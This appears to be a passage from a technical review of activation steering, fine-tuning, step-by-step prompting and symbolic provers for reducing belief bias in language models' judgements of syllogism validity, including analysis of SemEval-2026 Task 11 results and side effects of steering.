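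The earlier maps also exceeded the bound. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 97% with FFN-AST, even though each argument's target was its own counterpart and there was no repulsion. The correct answers came from using separate maps for valid and invalid arguments. A network that can't predict its targets exactly tends toward their average, and the average of the valid targets probably produces the answer "valid", since the model labels 72% of them valid.

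The alignment ratio compares accuracies, which don't show where the activations are, so it doesn't measure alignment. Because all six steered models end up between 96% and 98% accuracy, the ratio mostly reflects how badly each model did on abstract arguments. Attaching an outside classifier that was right 97% of the time would give almost the same ratios.

The overwriting objection to CEN-AST applies here too. In a side experiment, Maraia and colleagues trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the true label to choose between them. Accuracy was close to 100% in six languages other than English. They infer that the only remaining difficulty is telling valid arguments from invalid ones, but that is the whole task. The experiment suggests that the steered model gives whichever answer the chosen Abstractor corresponds to. In the main method, the single Abstractor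 has to tell valid from invalid arguments itself, using the model's activation. It has ample capacity to do so, since the published design works out at about 9.5 million adjustable weights per layer for Mistral-7B, trained on some 1,850 arguments.

### Separating the removal of content from the supply of answers

Training without validity labels would most directly test whether steering works by removing content. Each argument's target would be its own abstract counterpart, whether or not the model judged that counterpart correctly, with no repulsion loss and no separate map for each class. If steering works by removing content, the content effect should still disappear, but Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy should be about 83%, with most of its errors on valid arguments. If the content effect returned, the labels would have been responsible for removing it. The most surprising outcome would be accuracy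 staying at 96%, because neither explanation predicts it.

Testing the Abstractor on argument forms left out of its training would show whether it has learned more than a list of forms. The validity probes also lacked this control. An accuracy of 97% on new forms would be good evidence that the model represents validity, even if the steering overwrote the model's verdict.

Supervised training on familiar forms is enough for high scores. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained mDeBERTa, a small language model, on labelled syllogisms that a program had generated from all 256 forms. It scored 100% on the competition's English test with no content effect, even without the extra loss terms designed to reduce bias. mDeBERTa takes the whole text as input and had already been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so its task was easier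 than an Abstractor's. Still, its result shows that near-perfect, unbiased verdicts on syllogisms don't require a larger model's hidden reasoning ability.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry about flexible maps. It studies a method that matches a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm, and proves that if the matching map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In practice, the method found a perfect match even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The proof does not cover Abstractors, because the paper's maps are invertible and serve a different purpose, but it suggests a control. Researchers could train an Abstractor to predict the usual targets from the activations of a randomly initialised copy of the model, then insert its predictions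 into the trained model. If accuracy stayed near 97%, the Abstractor itself would be computing validity.

There is some evidence that steering toward what words and symbols share can help without a classifier choosing the answer. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, ran models on proofs written both in English and in logical notation. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions along which two sets of measurements vary together, and kept 32 of them. While a model reasons step by step, the method takes the part of each activation h that lies along those directions, Ph, and strengthens it:

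h + λ|h| × Ph/|Ph|.

The strength λ was at most 0.14. The steering pushes each activation in a direction that depends on what the activation already contains, so "amplifying" describes this method more accurately than it describes CEN-AST. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 11 points across five models and four reasoning tests. Random directions gave no consistent gain in a check on one test.

Llama-3.1-8B improved by 4 to 9 points, so it does have a usable relation between verbal and symbolic versions of an argument, at least when it writes out its reasoning. This makes noise alone a less likely explanation for Llama's failure with the earlier maps. But the gains are much smaller than those of the Abstractors, and the method does not isolate logical form. The shared directions respond most strongly to names and category words, and less to "not" or "every". For one test, the English and symbolic inputs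 used to find the directions ended with the same sentence stating the correct answer, which could explain part of what the inputs shared.

Fang and colleagues did not measure the content effect, and one of their tests uses invented words such as "wumpus", which nobody has beliefs about. Applying their method to syllogisms with all four combinations of validity and believability would show whether strengthening the shared directions makes a model less sensitive to believability or only more accurate overall.

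## Side effects of steering and transfer to other tasks and languages

Researchers have mostly tested steering on syllogisms like the ones they used to develop it. Steering that makes a model ignore believability might also damage abilities that depend on knowing what is believable, or it might stop working when the wording or language changes. Valentino and colleagues checked for some of these problems, as did Maraia and colleagues in both of their papers. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested their task-difference vector only on judgements of validity.

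### Predicting ordinary text

All three papers that checked for side effects measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 10 equally likely ones. The table gives the percentage by which steering raised perplexity. The rows for CEN-AST and the two learned maps cover Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In those rows, the last column uses each model's average over six other languages.

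| Method | Text | Rise in English | Rise in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector | Web pages | 2–9 | 2–12 |
| CEN-AST (class average) | Wikipedia | 2–4 | about 2 |
| RRN-AST (rotational map) | Wikipedia | 6–23 | 4–19 |
| FFN-AST (feed-forward map) | Wikipedia | 14–48 | 12–36 |
| Abstractors, strength 0.4 to 0.6 | Web pages | 5 or less | 5 or less |
| Abstractors, strength 0.8 or more | Web pages | over 10 | over 10 |

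The contrastive vector raised perplexity most in Gemma 2 9B, by 8.6% in English, 8.7% in German and 12.3% in Chinese. The increases for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-7B were at most 4%. Among the learned maps, FFN-AST raised perplexity most in Llama-3.1-8B, by 48% in English and 50% in German. Maraia and colleagues call the increases from the learned maps modest, which is hard to accept for Llama. For Gemma, their summary table gives average increases of 15% and 4% for the two maps outside English, but their figures for the individual languages average 19% and 8%.

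These percentages are hard to compare because the edits behind them were probably not the ones that improved the verdicts. Valentino and colleagues steer only the last token of a syllogism prompt. Changing one token in a passage of 1,024 could not raise perplexity by 12%, so their perplexity test must have steered many tokens, which disrupts the model more than normal use does.

The 2% rise under CEN-AST is surprisingly small. Taken literally, the method's formula replaces the activation at every token of a Wikipedia article with a class average. The later layers would then receive the same vector at every position, and the model could hardly predict anything, so the edit must have been much gentler. Until the researchers specify how they applied it, the small rise is weak evidence that CEN-AST is safe at the strength that gave Qwen 97% accuracy.

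A third difficulty concerns the Abstractors, which compute a target from the last token in one pass and blend it into earlier tokens in a second. If Maraia and colleagues used the same two passes on web pages, information about later words could have leaked into the predictions of earlier ones, which perplexity is supposed to exclude. The leak may be small, but it would make the Abstractors look less harmful than they are.

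### Reasoning tasks that steering was not built for

Valentino and colleagues also applied their syllogism vectors to two other tests. In ProntoQA, the model reads a chain of premises, usually about invented creatures such as wumpuses, and labels a statement about them true or false. Rulebreakers tests whether a model identifies inferences that fit a rule of logic but conflict with common sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

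| Model | ProntoQA, unsteered | ProntoQA, steered | Rulebreakers, unsteered | Rulebreakers, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 | 53.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 | 52.2 | 92.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

Llama and Qwen scored close to the 50% or so expected from guessing on ProntoQA before steering, and not far above it afterwards, though the paper describes their gains as good generalisation. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests 500 questions per test. In that case, Llama answered 20 more questions correctly after steering and Qwen 14 more. Whether those gains exceed chance depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Gemma answered 50 fewer questions correctly on ProntoQA and 32 fewer on Rulebreakers, which is too many for chance to explain.

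Some of this could be because steering made the models favour one answer. The researchers steered Llama and Qwen toward "valid" and Gemma toward "invalid", judging by the steering strengths that worked best without worked examples. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that a validity vector can also flip true-or-false judgements, so steering may have made "true" more likely in the first two models and "false" more likely in Gemma. Separate accuracies for true and false statements would show whether the models deduced better or worse.

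A made-up example shows what Rulebreakers is about:

> The parcel is in Paris or in France. The parcel is not in France. So the parcel is in Paris.

The form is "A or B; not B; so A", which is valid. But anyone who knows where Paris is will see that the conclusion contradicts the second premise, and will question the premises instead of looking for the parcel in Paris. The contradiction disappears when letters replace the names. A steering method that made a model attend only to form would therefore make it accept the inference and fail the test.

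The simpler explanation for Gemma's loss on Rulebreakers is that the vector disturbed its processing in general, rather than pushing it toward form. Gemma lost even more on ProntoQA, where attending to form should help, and its perplexity rose the most of the three models. If a push toward form were responsible, the losses on Rulebreakers should fall mainly on items where logic and common sense disagree. Valentino and colleagues give only overall scores, so this can't be checked from their results.

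In the abstract of their multilingual study, Maraia and colleagues also claim partial transfer to other tasks, but the paper contains no results on other tasks.

### Factual knowledge

In their paper on abstract arguments, Maraia and colleagues tested the Abstractors on a multilingual version of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They expected an edit that suppresses content to hurt accuracy more on factual subjects, such as high-school geography, college biology and world history, than on formal ones (abstract algebra and formal logic). In their graphs, accuracy falls in both groups as the steering strength grows, and more sharply on the factual subjects.

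The researchers take this as confirmation that the Abstractors act specifically on content. A simpler explanation is that accuracy started higher on the factual subjects, so it could drop more. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. A model that starts at 85% in geography can lose 60 points before reaching that level, while one that starts at 45% in abstract algebra can lose only 20. (These starting points are invented, but models of this size usually do score lower on algebra.) Dividing each loss by the difference between the starting accuracy and 25% would make the comparison fair.

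Average accuracy also fell on the reasoning subjects. This weakens the case that the Abstractors improve formal reasoning in general, since such an improvement might be expected to help with questions on formal logic. Maraia and colleagues suggest switching the steering off for other tasks. That works when a user knows in advance that a prompt asks about validity, but it doesn't help with questions that need both logic and facts.

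### New wording

Valentino and colleagues checked whether their steering vectors depend on the exact instruction. They computed each vector with one prompt, then gave the model a randomly chosen variant for each test argument. GPT-4.5 wrote the variants, some by paraphrasing the original instruction and some by guessing an instruction from five worked examples. Steering still reduced the content effect in Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, but the best strength changed somewhat, so a strength chosen on the original prompt would give slightly less than the best results.

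The variants all end with an unfinished sentence such as "The argument is logically", so the steered token always comes just before "valid" or "invalid". The test doesn't show whether the vector would work if the model had to answer "yes" or "no", or choose between options A and B. A vector that mainly made one of the two words more likely would pass this test but might fail with those other answer formats.

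Maraia and colleagues reworded the syllogisms themselves, for example by changing "No planets are stars" to "Planets are in no way stars". With CEN-AST steering, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.9% in Mistral-7B and from 87.4% to 83.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. Without steering, the rewording hardly affected these two models, so the benefit of steering shrank by four or five points in each. In Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy fell by ten points without steering and nine points with it, so the benefit stayed about the same.

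Gemma-2-9B's accuracies on reworded arguments are unusable. All four (67.63 unsteered, then 83.63, 77.52 and 75.13 with the three methods) are identical to the averages over ten languages in another table of the same paper, so one set must be a copying mistake.

Most of the benefit remains when the phrasing changes, which rules out dependence on the exact words but not on familiar argument forms. This result therefore does not establish Maraia and colleagues' conclusion that the methods have captured a true understanding of structure.

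### Other languages

The multilingual study built its steering from English arguments and applied it in nine other languages. Bengali, Swahili and Telugu are low-resource, meaning that little of their text appears in training data, and the other six are high-resource. The averages below come from the published accuracies for each language.

| Model | High-resource, unsteered | CEN-AST | FFN-AST | RRN-AST | Low-resource, unsteered | CEN-AST |
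|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 66.0 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.6 | 88.1 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 64.9 | 70.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5 | 79.1 | 75.2 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 84.5 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 58.1 | 69.7 |

In high-resource languages, moving activations to an English class average improves every model's results by about 19 to 27 points. In low-resource languages, three models gain 6 to 12 points, and Mistral gets slightly worse. Much of the drop in gains comes from the English-trained probe, which selects the wrong class more often in other languages.

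The low-resource columns also call for caution because some of the Bengali and Telugu entries for unsteered Llama must be wrong. The published ratios of accuracy to content effect imply content effects above 200 in those languages, but the maximum is 100.

Steering with a flexible map can reduce accuracy in languages other than English. With RRN-AST, Mistral scores 84% in English but 47% in Chinese and 45% in Russian, well below the 59% it scores in both languages without steering. This fits the researchers' view that the map overfitted to English. Mistral's accuracy with FFN-AST is also much lower outside English, but in high-resource languages it is still about 15 points higher than without steering.

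Maraia and colleagues say that both maps collapse, citing accuracies outside English of 48% for FFN-AST and 37% for RRN-AST on the arguments where the probe chose correctly. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall results. The probe's accuracy is 80.6%, so if FFN-AST scored 48% on those arguments, its overall accuracy could be at most about 58%, even if the model got every other argument right. The paper reports 69%. The overall accuracies are enough to show that RRN-AST fails, but the case against FFN-AST is weaker than the paper suggests.

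The Abstractors, which also train only on English, transfer better. With them, average bias-penalised accuracy over six models rises from 47.8 to 85.6 in high-resource languages and from 52.0 to 68.4 in low-resource ones. Gemma-3-12B does best, reaching 90.1 and 79.0. Mistral-7B rises from 30.0 to 75.4 in high-resource languages but only from 47.6 to 53.0 in low-resource ones, close to the 50 that a model would score by always answering "valid".

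The researchers attribute the weaker results to the models' poorer internal representations of languages they saw little of. That seems likely, since steering can use only what the activations contain. Their stronger claim, that the Abstractors have learned a logical transformation independent of language, doesn't follow, because a network that only recognised combinations of quantifiers could transfer in the same way.

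### Truth, open answers and longer arguments

Nobody has reported whether a model steered to judge validity can still tell true statements from false ones. This is the most obvious side effect to look for, because the methods are meant to weaken the influence of plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues could easily test this by applying the task-difference vector while rerunning the task in which their models labelled 1,056 single statements true or false. The vector points away from the average activation in that task, so some loss of accuracy would not be surprising.

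The cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 between validity and plausibility is a reason to test whether steering damages truth judgements, but it doesn't show how large the damage would be. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and willingness to refuse, while steering them one at a time in three models, including Qwen2.5-7B. Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average. Cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects. It could not have explained much more, because the effect between two behaviours often depends on which one is steered, and cosine similarity is the same either way. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

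Random vectors changed the behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. The side effects therefore come from the particular directions, not just from disturbing the model. However, Ong and colleagues steered every token of the prompt and the answer, so steering a single token may have smaller side effects.

Perplexity may miss such changes altogether, because a model's opinions or judgements can apparently shift even when its next-token predictions barely change. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on 18 datasets. By default, it discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a small amount, but all five methods still had substantial side effects. For instance, steering against hallucination moved models'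 political answers by as much as 25% to the right and 28% to the left.

Steering can make a model less safe even when its aim looks harmless. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that a vector for shorter answers made Qwen2.5-7B comply with more harmful requests. It also found that removing part of a vector could reduce this side effect without weakening the intended one, so it may be fixable once someone has measured it.

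Steering can also improve average performance while making results worse on many individual inputs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) attributes this to researchers learning a shift that turns bad examples into good ones, then applying it to every example, including those that were already good. This seems to have happened in Qwen2.5-32B, where the task-difference vector corrected the model's answers on many conflict items but made its answers wrong on almost as many belief-consistent ones.

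Truthfulness in open answers is also untested. The syllogism studies score a single word, so they can't show whether a steered model invents facts, gives thinner explanations or defends its verdict badly. Ong and colleagues found that the most common side effect by far was a change in how much the model elaborated, which a one-word verdict would not show. Siu and colleagues include a test in which a model chooses between a true statement and a plausible falsehood. This would be a useful first check, although it doesn't test open answers.

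A syllogism contains only one inference, so a method needs only one steering target for the whole text. In an argument with five steps, four may be valid and one invalid, and a reader usually wants to know which one fails. Steering every token toward "invalid" would not identify it. A method would have to classify each step separately and change the steering direction between steps, and an error at one step could affect the activations at all later ones. ProntoQA, which uses chains of premises, comes closest to testing this so far, and the only clear change there was Gemma's ten-point drop.

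## Steering compared with step-by-step prompting, fine-tuning and symbolic provers

There are simpler ways to get correct verdicts from a model than editing its activations. A user can ask it to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). A developer can train it further on labelled arguments (fine-tuning). The model can also translate the argument into symbols and have an ordinary program check its validity.

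The evidence on step-by-step prompting is conflicting. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning nearly removes the content effect, while Maraia and colleagues found it was the weakest of the three remedies they compared.

### Two results for step-by-step reasoning

In the ten models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, content effects ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 when the models answered immediately and from −0.006 to 0.147 when they reasoned first. The effect in Qwen3-14B fell from 0.213 to below 0.02. But even with reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 71% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions, compared with 96% of those with plausible ones, and the small effect in Qwen3-32B did not change.

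On the same test arguments, reasoning also raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 81.6% to 94.6%, while steering with the task-difference vector hardly changed it. Reasoning cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096, and steering cut it slightly further, to 0.072. With reasoning, the model got far more of both kinds of conflict item right and almost none of the other items wrong.

Maraia and colleagues report an average bias-penalised accuracy of 58.1 for immediate answers, 72.0 for step-by-step reasoning and 97.0 for Abstractors, which are networks that steer a model's activations toward those of abstract arguments. Reasoning helped all six models, but Mistral-7B gained only four points and ended at 34.3. Without Mistral, the difference between reasoning and steering falls from 25 points to about 18, so Mistral does not explain most of it.

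Three models appear in both studies. The table puts them on the same scale, using bias-penalised accuracies calculated from the results of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Their paper gives two slightly different results for Qwen3-14B with reasoning.

| Model | Immediate, Bertolazzi | Reasoning, Bertolazzi | Immediate, Maraia | Reasoning, Maraia | Abstractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 76 | 51 | 82 | 95 |
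| Qwen3-14B | 68 | 95 or 97 | 72 | 83 | 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 94 | 79 | 87 | 97 |

Reasoning adds about 30 points for Qwen2.5-7B in both studies, so the results conflict only for the other two models. Harder arguments are an unlikely cause, because when the models answered immediately, all three did slightly better on Maraia and colleagues' arguments than on the other study's.

### Short answers and cut-off replies

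The difference in prompts could matter more. Maraia and colleagues told the models to ignore how realistic the statements were, which should have helped, but also to "be concise and conclude within a few sentences". Bertolazzi and colleagues asked Gemma only to think step by step. Gemma may have done worse in Maraia and colleagues' study because the request to be concise made it reason less.

Brevity cannot fully explain Qwen3-14B's results, because both teams asked it to be concise. But Maraia and colleagues also stopped every reply at 512 tokens, which may have cut off the long chains of reasoning that Qwen3 models are trained to write. If a reply had no clear verdict, the scoring program searched its last 200 characters for "valid" or "invalid", so it could have counted an unfinished reply as an answer. Counting the replies that reached the limit would show whether this happened often.

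Bias-penalised accuracy also doesn't show whether believability still influenced the answers. Qwen3-14B's score of 83.1 could mean 83% accuracy with no content effect, or 91% accuracy with a nine-point content effect. Cut-off replies could produce the first result, while the second would mean that believability still biased the reasoning.

Belief can certainly enter a chain of reasoning. Maraia and colleagues quote a model's reply to this invalid argument:

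> All cows are mammals. Some mammals are not birds. So no birds are cows.

The model labeled the argument valid, partly on the ground that a bird is not a mammal. That is true, and the conclusion would follow if it were a premise, but the argument doesn't state it. Writing out the steps gave the model an opportunity to add outside knowledge.

A more structured procedure may prevent this. *Thinking in Schemas* (2026) has models work out the logical form before applying it to the concrete argument. It reports higher accuracy than existing approaches and a much smaller content effect, both with prompting alone in large models and with further training in smaller ones.

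The comparison between reasoning and Abstractors is uneven because the Abstractors learned from labelled arguments in the same forms as the test arguments, while the prompt contained no worked examples. It is fairer to compare the Abstractors with a model fine-tuned on the same data.

### Fine-tuning

Maraia and colleagues used a variant of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small correction to a model's weights. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

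W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the setting used here, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. The variant, PiSSA, starts training from the strongest components of W, which speeds it up. The training data contained each argument twice, once in ordinary words and once with letters.

On average, fine-tuning scored 95.9 in English and the Abstractors 97.0. These averages don't cover the same data as steering's, because the researchers tested steering on all three thirds of the arguments but the other remedies on only one. They write that the other remedies covered three models, though their main table gives English results for six. The next table averages results from the three models for which they report every method on the same third.

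| Method | English | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractors | 96.0 | 84.3 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.1 | 85.4 | 66.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 61.9 | 50.2 | 52.9 |

Steering and fine-tuning perform about equally well. Steering's lead in English comes entirely from Mistral-7B, where it scored 94.8 and fine-tuning scored 88.1. Fine-tuning did better in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers chose the steering strength from ten values but list only one learning rate for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with more carefully chosen settings might have closed the gap in Mistral.

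The five Abstractors used to steer Mistral-7B have about 47 million adjustable weights, while the LoRA fine-tuning adds about 14 million. This casts doubt on Maraia and colleagues' claim that steering is lighter. Users can also remove a LoRA correction to get the original model back, although the paper argues that steering is easier to switch off. Fine-tuning may still do more damage to other abilities while it is active, but the paper reports perplexity and exam results only for the steered models.

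Bertolazzi and colleagues mention that an earlier study, by Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), used made-up words to fine-tune models against the content effect. To see why this should help, suppose that 80% of the valid arguments in a training set have plausible conclusions and 80% of the invalid ones have implausible conclusions. A model that judged only by plausibility would be right 80% of the time, and training would reinforce the habit. If "blargs" and "zimons" replace the nouns, the conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable, so the model has to find another way to predict the label.

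But training only on made-up words never penalises the model for relying on belief, so the habit could return with ordinary words. Showing it each argument in both made-up and ordinary words, with the same label, teaches it that the words make no difference. This pairing matters less when the ordinary arguments are balanced, as they were for Maraia and colleagues, because a model that went by plausibility would then be right only half the time.

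### A common test

Teams could use any of these remedies in SemEval-2026 Task 11, "Disentangling Content and Formal Reasoning in Large Language Models". SemEval is an annual workshop where teams compete on shared problems about the meaning of language. The organisers, who include Marco Valentino and Leonardo Ranaldi from the steering studies, supplied 960 labelled English syllogisms for training and ran the final evaluation in January and early February 2026.

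The task had four parts. The leading scores below come from the leaderboards partly reproduced in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026).

| Subtask | What the system must do | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge validity in English | 100 for at least nine entries |
| 2 | Judge validity in English and pick out the relevant premises | 100, 100, 99.5, 54.4 |
| 3 | Judge validity in 12 languages | 100, 100, 100, 82.6 |
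| 4 | Judge validity and pick out the relevant premises in 12 languages | 97.2, 49.5, 48.5, 45.2 |

The score for subtasks 1 and 3 is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the content effect is the averaged score that also rises with response bias. For subtasks 2 and 4, the top line is the average of accuracy and a measure of how well the system picked the premises.

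For example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15 on subtask 1. Their score is therefore 96.34 / (1 + ln(1 + 2.15)), or 44.86.

The system lost more than half of the possible score, although it made only seven mistakes on 191 arguments. Under this formula, the first mistake lowers the score the most. Two entries made just one mistake each, and both scored 57.68. Another entry made four mistakes and scored 95.81, evidently because one fell in each of the four cells and the differences between cells almost cancelled out.

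Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large a content effect chance alone produces. If a system has the same accuracy a in every cell, and each cell contains N arguments, its expected content effect is about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN).

With 48 arguments per cell and an accuracy of 98%, this gives 2.3, enough to cut the score to less than half that of a perfect system. Li and colleagues' system would be expected to have a content effect of about 3.1 by chance, and the measured value was 2.15, so there is no sign of a real effect. Kartáč and colleagues compared the entries on subtask 1 with simulated unbiased systems, and only four had a content effect significantly different from chance. Among systems without perfect scores, the ranking is therefore a poor guide to which are less biased.

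*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* concludes that step-by-step reasoning does not always reduce content effects, but its evidence has the same problem. In Llama 4 Maverick, worked examples with reasoning produced a content effect of 10.1, compared with 3.8 for worked examples without it. Each figure comes from 200 arguments, and an unbiased model with 85% accuracy would show a content effect of about 5.7 on that many. Luck and a general preference for one answer could each explain part of the difference.

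### Parsers, provers and trained models

Several of the systems with perfect scores on subtask 1 determine validity by looking up the argument's form in a table. Muhamad and colleagues use Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." A short program then reads the quantifiers and the order of the terms and checks whether the combination is among the 24 valid forms. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar table and extracts the form with both pattern matching and a language model.

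| System on subtask 1 | What decides validity | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues | Table of valid forms | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fu and colleagues | Table of valid forms | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | The model | 98.4 | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3 | 2.2 | 44.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Prover9, a theorem prover | 95.3 | 3.2 | 39.1 |

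Li and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B on arguments and on copies of them with placeholders in place of the real things mentioned. They found this more reliable than prompting, structured step-by-step reasoning or voting among several replies. They also combined the trained model with a stronger commercial one that had made a single mistake, and the combination scored 100. If this was the trained model with seven mistakes, the two must have disagreed on eight arguments, with the trained model wrong on seven. The perfect score then depends on how the team chose which answer to change.

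Perfect agreement with the labels is also partly a matter of convention. Muhamad and colleagues give this example of Gemini being misled by a believable conclusion:

> No bikes are cars. All bikes are vehicles. So some vehicles are bikes.

The organisers labelled the argument invalid, and Gemini called it valid. The conclusion does follow from the second premise alone if bikes exist, and the competition assumes that the things mentioned exist. The argument is invalid only in the sense that it isn't a proper syllogism. The table rejects it because "bikes" appears in both premises and the conclusion. Kartáč and colleagues, whose prover checks only whether the conclusion follows, attribute six of their ten test errors to differences of this kind.

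*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* describes a system in which five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument. The system uses a prover, Z3, only when the vote is three to two. A language model then extracts the premises P₁ and P₂ and the conclusion C, and Z3 checks that P₁ and P₂ can be true together and that P₁, P₂ and "not C" cannot. If both hold, the argument is valid.

The researchers tested the system by cross-validation on the 960 training arguments. The vote was close on 76 of them. Z3's answer replaced the majority answer 30 times and was correct in 19 of those cases, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. The researchers suggest that close votes mark arguments where believability has swayed some of the models. The evidence for this is weak, because the vote alone was almost equally accurate for believable and unbelievable conclusions.

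When Z3 was used on every argument, it was right only 74.7% of the time. Its logic was sound, but the extracted premises were often wrong. In one case the extraction apparently turned "There are no humans that are not made of glass" into a claim that no humans are made of glass. Such mistakes usually make a valid argument invalid and seldom do the reverse, so the system accepted only about half of the valid arguments and rejected 98% of the invalid ones. Its official content effect was 26.3, but nearly all of that was response bias. Believable conclusions changed its accuracy by less than four points, and in the opposite direction to belief bias.

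*AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) compared activation steering with step-by-step prompting, symbolic representations and fine-tuning. The best score, 31.2, came from Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on written-out reasoning and symbolic versions of the arguments, using a prompt that another language model had improved. Llama 3.1 scored 31.0 with the same treatment. These scores come from arguments held back from the training set, so they are not directly comparable with the leaderboard.

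### Why a perfect parser says little about the model

When a system parses an argument and looks up its form in a table, the table determines whether the argument is valid. The language model only translates the sentences, which it could do perfectly even if its own judgments of validity depended entirely on how plausible the conclusion was.

The experiments of Kartáč and colleagues come close to demonstrating this. They used Qwen3-4B in three ways on 500 training arguments:

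| Role of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Translates, and Prover9 decides | 95.8 | 2.3 |
| Judges the original argument | 84.2 | 14.7 |
| Translates, then judges its own formulas | 79.2 | 20.2 |

The model's translations were accurate enough to produce almost perfect verdicts, but the model was worse at judging the formulas than the original English. The formulas still used English words as names, so believability could have influenced those judgments too. The first row alone doesn't show either weakness.

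A verdict can be correct even when the translation is wrong. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their method with an argument that begins "Some housecats enjoy chasing mice" and concludes that all cats are animals. Their standard form begins "All B are A", with B for felines and A for animals, and concludes that all cats are felines. Both arguments are invalid, so the table would still give the right answer.

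SemEval encouraged entries that explain where reasoning biases come from, but scored them only on whether their answers were correct and balanced. Steering is more useful for explaining these biases. If adding a vector changes a model's verdict, the later layers must respond to that direction. A parser bypasses the model's judgement, so it can't be used to test how the model reaches a verdict.

Steering could also have a practical advantage when a text contains no neat argument to parse. A parser needs exactly the right premises and a conclusion, each in a form it recognises. When Muhamad and colleagues' parser ran without a translation step, it rejected a valid French argument because the French version used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine". This left two terms instead of three, and the conclusion repeated the first premise. Editing activations doesn't require the text to fit a template,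 and it could in principle be done while a model is writing an essay or weighing evidence. No one has yet shown that the steering methods tested on syllogisms work in those settings. They also need access to the model's activations, whereas a parser can use any model that returns text.
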